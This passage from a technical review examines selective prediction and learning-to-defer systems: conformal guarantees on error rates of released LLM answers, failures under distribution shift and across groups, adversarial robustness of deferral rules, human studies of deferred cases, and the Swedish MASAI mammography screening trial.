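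Any such guarantee depends on how accurately answers are marked as right or wrong. On a dataset with long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and found that a common word-overlap score had mislabeled 45 of them. A language model's similarity rating made 4 mistakes after they calibrated it. This let them guarantee that the true error rate was on average at most 5 points above the measured one, so a certified 5% could mean 10%. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) finds the same dependence on labels when models write database queries.

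Random labeling mistakes tend to make the system too cautious instead. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels, coverage fell from 85% to 57%, because most of the flips made right answers look wrong.

### Limiting the risk itself

Limiting risk, the error rate among released answers, is harder. Raising the threshold never adds errors, but it can raise the risk by removing correct answers. If 10 of 100 released answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes only 20 correct ones, the risk rises from 10% to 12.5%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the standard conformal theorem therefore doesn't apply directly.

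An earlier method handled this by scoring each released error 1 − *α* and each released correct answer −*α*. The risk is within the target when the expected total is zero or less, so the method chose the most permissive threshold that met this condition on the calibration data, with a small correction. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which the rule's risk exceeds the target. The total moves up and down as the threshold falls, so the rule can pick a threshold where the calibration total is low only by chance.

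Their repair starts from a threshold already known to be safe and relaxes it by a limited amount. Suppose the safe threshold answers half of all questions with a risk of 4%, and the target is 10%. With 1,000 calibration questions, one version of the method may accept at most 33 more of the calibration answers. Even if all 33 were wrong, there would be 20 + 33 = 53 errors among 533 answers, or 9.9%. Allowing for this worst case limits the gain in coverage to about 3 percentage points. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets, so an operator with only one set may do better to test thresholds in a fixed order. That method limits the risk with high probability, even if the risk doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises.

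Sometimes no useful threshold can meet the target. If a share *μ* of the model's answers is wrong and *μ* is above *α*, the system must abstain on at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of the questions, even with a perfect confidence score. At *μ* = 24% and *α* = 10%, this is 15.6%. Of 1,000 answers, removing 156 wrong ones leaves 84 errors among 844. Real scores also remove right answers, so they need more abstention. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target (from 5% to 20%), and the best of three methods could certify only 80. Most were easy cases such as extracting fields from text, where the average error was 3%. None of the 80 exceeded its target in the main test.

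### A guarantee for the average

Suppose a bank's chatbot gets 1% of its answers to existing customers wrong and 10% of its answers to new ones. If new customers receive 10% of the answers, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, and the bank can truthfully promise an error rate below 2%. After an advertising campaign, new customers receive half of the answers and the error rate rises to 5.5%, although the model has not changed. Even before the campaign, the promise misled new customers, who got wrong answers 10% of the time.

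Salem and colleagues produced this failure with real models. They calibrated one threshold on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. Qwen3-4B's risk exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials, and Llama-3.1-8B's did in 32%. Average risk was still just under 10%, so many of these violations were probably small. They defined difficulty by the same confidence score that the threshold used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used a different model's score to define difficulty, three models still exceeded the target in 31% to 39% of trials.

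Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced violations to zero for Qwen and Llama. If the risk is within the target in every group, it is also within the target for any mixture of those groups. But each group needs its own labelled answers. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 10% in all of five groups at once, each group needs at least 44 labelled answers with no errors. With 100 groups, each needs only 73, but a rare group may not have that many.

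Certifying every group at once also lowers coverage. The full method of Salem and colleagues, which does this, had no violations in 500 unshifted trials with either model. It answered 48% of the questions with each model, compared with 85% for Qwen and 70% for Llama under a single threshold.

### When a higher threshold hurts

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that a stricter threshold can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. The paper covers five image and text datasets in which models rely on misleading clues. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold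 rose.

Abstaining on low-confidence cases lowers accuracy for a group when the model is confident in a larger share of its wrong answers than its right ones. Suppose it gets 60 of a group's 100 cases right, and is highly confident in 20 of those 60 answers and in 30 of the 40 wrong ones. A strict threshold keeps only those 50 high-confidence answers, and accuracy drops from 60% to 40%.

For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It may then confidently clear a patient who has the fluid but no tube, and who may be undiagnosed and untreated. A system that defers only low-confidence cases would not send that X-ray to a radiologist.

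Jones and colleagues also tested whether unequal starting accuracy alone explained the gaps. They compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picked them at random, regardless of group. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst group.

Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't help if the confidence score ranks a group's errors above its right answers. The system would have to abstain on the whole group, whose members might then wait longer for a human decision. Jones and colleagues had more success with training that concentrates on the worst-performing group. Once accuracy was similar across groups when the model answered every case, raising the threshold improved accuracy for all of them. The method requires a group label for each training example, which many datasets don't include.

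### Several limits at once

An organisation may want to limit both the gap between groups and the number of deferrals. It can't do this by checking the model and the expert separately, because two fair decision-makers can form an unfair system. Suppose two groups of applicants each contain equal numbers of salaried and self-employed people. The model approves all salaried applicants and nobody else. The expert approves the salaried applicants in group A and the self-employed ones in group B. Alone, each approves half of each group. But if the system defers all self-employed applicants to the expert, it approves 50% of group A and 100% of group B.

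Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, therefore choose the model's decision and the deferral rule together. They first estimate how likely each label and the expert are to be right. For each case, the system then picks the option with the highest value of

chance of being right − Σ *k*ⱼ × (effect on limit *j*),

where the weights *k*ⱼ are set so that the limits hold on average. For a limit on deferrals, *k* works like the consultation fee in earlier sections. For a limit on the gap in approval rates, approving someone from the group with the higher rate lowers the score, and approving someone from the other group raises it. Deferring counts in proportion to how likely the expert is to approve.

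The best rule may involve deferring some cases at random. If experts can take half of all cases, and two types that each make up 40% of cases would benefit from review, the system can defer all of one type and a random quarter of the other. Without randomness, choosing the best set of types to defer within the experts' capacity is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Random deferral may be hard to defend to an applicant who got no human review when someone with an identical case did.

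On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and ACSIncome, which uses census data, the method kept closer to its fairness limits than the comparison methods did. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated probabilities are and assumes that new cases resemble old ones.

### Uncertainty about the deferral rule

A deferral rule compares the model's estimated chance of being right with the expert's, and either estimate may be poor. If an expert got 45 of 50 similar cases right, the 95% confidence interval for her accuracy runs from 78% to 97%. When the model is 88% likely to be right, 50 cases are too few to tell which of them should decide.

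Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, account for uncertainty about whether to defer. Conformal prediction normally produces a set of plausible labels, but here it produces a set of plausible allocations, which can include both "answer" and "defer". When the set includes both, the system can abstain or check whether the model and the expert agree. Fang and Nalisnick report safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection. However, abstaining leaves more cases unresolved, and checking for agreement takes more expert time.

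*No Need for Learning to Defer?* accepts the model's answer when conformal prediction leaves only one plausible label. Conformal prediction usually guarantees that, say, 90% of all label sets contain the right label, but it doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy for the single-label sets. If 60% of cases get a single label and all the sets that miss the right label are among them, the error rate for those cases is 10/60, or 17%. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, study error guarantees for the predictions that a two-label classifier accepts.

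### Inputs altered on purpose

None of these guarantees holds when someone alters inputs to mislead the system. Small changes to an image can make the deferral rule send it to the wrong place, even if the model and the experts are unaffected. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* that an attacker could overload an expert, or send extra cases to a partner who is paid per case.

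On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, small deliberate changes to the inputs reduced the accuracy of a standard system from 72.8% to 17.2%. Training the rule to give the same decision for slightly altered inputs kept accuracy at 49.8% under attack. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 67.0%, so the protection is worthwhile only where someone has a reason to interfere. The theory covers changes up to a chosen size and shows that the training objective leads towards the best robust rule, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate.

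### What is possible after a shift

Kotte proves that no system that sometimes answers can guarantee to keep its risk within a target at all times, under every possible change, if it learns only whether its released answers were right. Once such a system stops answering, it gets no more evidence about whether answering has become safe, so it may exceed the target if it starts again. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) sets the weaker goal of controlling the risk over a long run of questions, which allows errors while the system learns.

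Kotte also moved thresholds between datasets without recalibrating them, and error exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each result did no better. However, its formula as printed *lowers* the threshold after an error, so the comparison is weak evidence against adaptive methods in general. A monitor that also received the right answers for withheld cases never exceeded the target. It probably withheld nearly everything on those transfers, where average error was at least 40%, but it released 65% to 97% of outputs on easier data.

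Some shifts can be detected without labels. The bank can see that new customers now receive half of the answers, and if the risk for each kind of customer is unchanged, it can immediately calculate the new overall risk of 5.5%. Hendrickx and colleagues describe filters that reject unfamiliar inputs before the model sees them. But if a tax rate changes, customers may ask the same questions and the model may give the same answers with the same confidence, even though those answers are now wrong. The bank needs fresh labels or another source of current facts to detect these errors.

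Detecting a large change takes fairly few labels. Suppose the bank checks 200 random released answers each month and raises an alarm if it finds eight or more errors. If the risk is still 1.9%, about 4% of monthly checks raise a false alarm. If the risk has risen to 5.5%, about 86% of monthly checks detect the change.

Recalibrating can be cheap too. Salem and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, and the risk at the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the target. A threshold calibrated with the new prompt brought it down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. In another test, they calibrated Llama-3.1-8B afresh on school science questions with different numbers of labels:

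| New labelled questions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 10% takes at least 29 answers without an error, so 25 labels are too few. Keeping the old threshold, which came from a harder set of questions, gave 29% coverage. Moon's transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA went from easier questions to harder ones, which is the more dangerous direction.

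The new labels should include some answers the system withheld. Released answers are enough to test a stricter threshold, but they contain no evidence about a looser one.

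## Do deferral systems work with real people?

In most papers on deferral, researchers simulate the expert or reuse answers that people gave years earlier for another purpose, rather than showing cases to people. Mou and colleagues, for example, mostly simulated their drifting experts. In one test, Dang and colleagues pooled old labels for the same set of photographs into three groups and treated each group as one expert.

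Old labels are at least real human answers, but the people who gave them saw an ordinary mix of cases. Someone who works with a deferral system sees mostly hard cases, may know why the model deferred them, may see the model's guess, and may tire as the cases pile up. Researchers who test on old labels assume that none of this changes the answers.

The stored "expert" is often a mix of several people. Each picture in GalaxyZoo, a set of galaxy photographs, has labels from 30 volunteers. A common set-up treats the majority vote as the right answer and one label, drawn at random, as the expert's decision. The "expert" is then a different volunteer for each picture, so it has none of the personal strengths that a deferral rule is supposed to exploit.

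### Measuring what deferral adds

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, by Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, treats deferral like a medical treatment and estimates its effect on the outcomes of deferred cases. This effect is simple to calculate if the operator has both the model's and the expert's decision on every deferred case. It is +1 for a case if only the expert is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

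Suppose a system defers 100 of 1,000 X-rays to an expert, who reads 80 of them correctly. The model would have read 55 correctly. Deferral raises accuracy on those X-rays by 25 percentage points, but it raises the whole system's accuracy by only 2.5 points because the system defers only a tenth of the cases. Papers usually report the smaller number, which doesn't separate how much deferral helps from how often the system defers.

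Palomba and colleagues calculated the effect of deferral for several datasets with old labels. When the system deferred 10% of cases, the gain on those cases was about 27 points for everyday photographs and 30 for hate speech. On GalaxyZoo, deferring more than 30% of cases lowered accuracy, and the gains from deferring less were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On chest X-rays, deferral clearly helped for male patients, while the gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral did not benefit the women, but a test of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

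### Comparing cases near the threshold

Sometimes the model's answers on deferred cases aren't available. For example, a vendor may refuse to release them to an auditor. The operator then has only the model's decisions below the deferral threshold and only the expert's above it. Palomba and colleagues use a method from economics called *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just above and just below the threshold.

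Suppose a hospital's system gives each X-ray a deferral score and defers to the radiologist when the score is 0.70 or higher.

| Deferral score | Who decides | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.65 | Model | 88% |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | Model | 84% |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | Radiologist | 90% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | Radiologist | 88% |

If the bands are equally large, the radiologist is right 89% of the time and the model 86%, but this 3-point difference is unfair to the radiologist, who gets the harder cases. The method instead fits a line to the accuracies on each side of the threshold and extends both lines to it. The model's accuracy falls by 4 points per band, and the middle of its last band is half a band from the threshold of 0.70, so its line reaches 82% at the threshold. The radiologist's line reaches 91%. Deferring a case at the threshold therefore raises accuracy by an estimated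 9 points.

The result holds only near a score of 0.70, because we can compare the radiologist and the model on similar cases only there. For X-rays with a score of 0.775, the radiologist is right 88% of the time, but nobody recorded what the model would have predicted. The effect would be 12 points if the model's accuracy kept falling at the same rate, to 76%, but 6 points if it levelled off at 82%.

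Even a local result is useful for setting the threshold. If the effect is positive, deferring slightly more would raise accuracy, provided the radiologist has time. At the most accurate threshold, the effect should be about zero. Palomba and colleagues saw this pattern in simulated data, but most of their estimates on the real datasets were too noisy to draw conclusions from.

The method also assumes that neither the radiologists' nor the model's accuracy would jump at the threshold for some other reason. The radiologists' accuracy might jump if they take extra care over cases they know the system has deferred. Suppose they got 86% of borderline cases right before the hospital introduced the system, and the extra care raises this to 91%. Giving a borderline case to the model then lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points compared with the hospital's old practice, so the estimate of 9 is too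 high.

### Telling people about the deferral

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, by Bondi, Koster and colleagues, tested whether people do take extra care. Their system sorts photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti by whether they show an animal. It defers about 1% of them, which would cut human review from roughly 300 hours a month to 3.

The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each one 80 photographs that the system had deferred. Some photographs came with a message that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, some with both and some with neither. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures in the bottom row are calculated from published averages.

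| | No mention of deferral | "AI model deferred" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

People did better when they were told that the model had deferred, and worse when they were shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but didn't record how long anyone took.

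The harm from showing people the prediction is easier to explain, because people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. Where the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so the prediction had less room to help than to mislead. Without any message about deferral, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

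The size of this harm depends on how the researchers chose the photographs. The model was right on half of the photographs they picked, but on 57.7% of all the deferred photographs. At that accuracy, if the two effects stayed the same, the average loss from showing the prediction would shrink from 1.8 points to about 0.7, and above 63% showing it would start to help. The result is therefore not a general argument for hiding predictions. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their particular results would carry over to other datasets or to more expert participants. Two specialists who had worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same test, and both did better when they knew about the deferral, but their other results differed.

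People may also do better when the system picks the right cases for them, even if it doesn't tell them it has deferred. Palomba and colleagues cite a 2023 user study by Hemmer, Westphal and others in which the system didn't announce its deferrals, but results still improved when it took account of where people outperform the model.

### When most deferred cases have the same answer

A deferral rule also changes the mix of cases that people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained deferral systems on data in which one class was rare. The systems were less confident about that class and deferred it more often. With two of the three methods, about 90% of the deferred GalaxyZoo cases belonged to a single class.

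The researchers then asked people to sort 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. They randomly assigned each person to a set in which 50%, 90% or 10% of the galaxies were smooth, and gave no feedback. After they excluded people who kept leaving the browser tab, 226 remained. People given the 50% set were right 75% of the time, compared with 65% and 66% for those given the other two sets.

People made most of their errors on the common class. They recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies in the even set but only 62% in the set that was 90% smooth, where they got 86% of the rare non-smooth galaxies right. So they called only about 57% of the galaxies in that set smooth. They seem to have expected a more even split and adjusted their answers towards it. Consistent with this, people with lopsided sets were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones.

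This is the opposite of a well-known problem in airport security and cancer screening, where people miss *rare* targets. Trained screeners know that most bags are harmless, whereas these participants knew nothing about the mix of cases they would see. Telling people that the mix may be lopsided might remove much of the effect, and Pesenti and colleagues suggest trying it.

It's also unclear how often real systems produce such lopsided sets. The researchers created the 90% sets by removing training data. In their one naturally imbalanced dataset, chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. The three methods each deferred a tenth of all cases, including 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the test images had the same mixture as the training images, 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays would show a collapsed lung, making the radiologist's cases less lopsided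 than the full set of X-rays.

The result still matters for the causal framework because both of its methods assume that what happens to one case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers. In this experiment, accuracy on the same kind of galaxy depended on which other galaxies were in the set. An operator who moves the threshold may therefore change the expert's accuracy on cases the system was already deferring.

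### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest experiment close to deferral is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a breast cancer screening trial in southwest Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the AI procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total.

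The software determined whether one or two readers examined each case but never decided a case by itself, so this isn't deferral in the full sense. The table combines the main results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

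| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The number of readings fell by 44% with AI, both in the interim analysis of 80,000 women and in the full trial. The trial mainly tested whether cancers found between screenings would become more common, since some of these are cancers that radiologists missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's standard of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

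Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were found between screenings. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. However, the extra cancers were mainly small and invasive, and the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer was no more common in the AI group.

### Triage or decision support?

The AI group differed from the control group in several ways at once, so this result does not prove that sending the hard cases to more people works. Its radiologists had fewer examinations to read twice, and they saw the risk score of each one. After a first look at examinations scored 8 to 10, they could turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. They were also told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make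 radiologists quicker to dismiss doubtful findings in low-risk examinations and slower to do so in high-risk ones.

The trial measured only the combined effect of triage and decision support, which was 76 more cancers detected. Triage might have reduced detections by 20 while decision support added 96, or triage might have added 10 and decision support 66. Comparing the trial's two groups cannot separate these effects, however many women take part.

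Other evidence suggests that triage is more likely to have reduced the number of cancers found than to have increased it. Its only direct effect is to remove the second reader from examinations with scores of 1 to 9, which shouldn't find more cancers unless the remaining reader becomes more careful. Any loss was probably small. In the interim analysis, only 36 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group had scores below 10. If the same share held in the control group, about 39 of its 262 cancers would have had such scores, and triage would have lost only those that the first reader overlooked. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the scores and marks.

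Some of the AI group's lead in cancers found may also have come from practice. The lead grew from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software and trusting it more. Chance could also explain a rise of this size.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists read examinations without seeing the AI's results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software acted as an independent third reader and sent suspicious examinations to a joint discussion. Its scores and marks therefore couldn't influence the first readings, but two radiologists still read every examination, so the study doesn't test triage either.

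### The cheapest study that would separate them

A first estimate for mammography would need no new readings. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms for reanalysis. Researchers could run the software on the control group's images and count the cancers with scores of 1 to 9 that only the second radiologist caught. Triage alone would have missed these cancers. But this is again a test on old labels. The first radiologist knew that a colleague would also read the images, and might have been more careful as the only reader.

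To find out how people behave, researchers have to vary triage and decision support separately. The cheapest way is a reading study with stored X-rays whose correct answers are known, so that no patient is at risk and nobody has to wait two years for outcomes. Suppose the system defers a quarter of cases. Each radiologist would do four sessions in random order:

| | Model's output hidden | Model's output shown |
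|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture of cases | 50 deferred, 150 others | 50 deferred, 150 others |
| Deferred cases only, and the radiologist knows it | 50 deferred | 50 deferred |

The researchers would randomly assign cases to sessions for each radiologist, so that no radiologist sees a case twice but every case appears under all four conditions. They would then compare accuracy on the deferred cases alone. The difference between the rows would be the total effect of deferral, including both the message and the changed mix of cases, and the difference between the columns would be the effect of decision support.

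About 24 radiologists should give the study a better than 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between rows or columns, if they get 75% of the deferred cases right on average and the true effect varies between them with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 3.5-point difference, the gain from mentioning deferral in the Serengeti experiment, would take a little over 40. Neither group would be large enough to show reliably whether the model's output helps more with one mixture than the other.

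Each radiologist would read 500 cases. At 50 cases an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume for mammograms, that would take 10 hours each and 240 hours in total, or £24,000 at £100 an hour. A trial run with online volunteers would cost far less. Bondi and colleagues paid their 198 participants £7 each, which is under £1,400 in total.

For each reading, the study should record the radiologist's answer, confidence and time taken; the reading's position in the session; the model's answer and deferral score; and the correct label. Researchers could then calculate the effect of deferral case by case. The times would show whether people slow down for deferred cases, which the Serengeti experiment left open.

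The most useful comparison for the rest of the field would be between the two sessions with the output hidden. Most papers rely on stored labels from people who read an ordinary mixture of cases without help. If radiologists did equally well on the same cases when they knew that a system had deferred them, researchers could use those labels with more confidence. A difference of 5 points in either direction would cast doubt on many published comparisons between deferral methods, since the methods often differ by less than that.

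Radiologists may behave differently when a real patient is waiting, so a hospital would still want to check the result in practice. It could do this easily by adapting a method from the Swedish trial, in which radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. A hospital that already uses such software could roll a die to decide whether to switch on the scores and marks.
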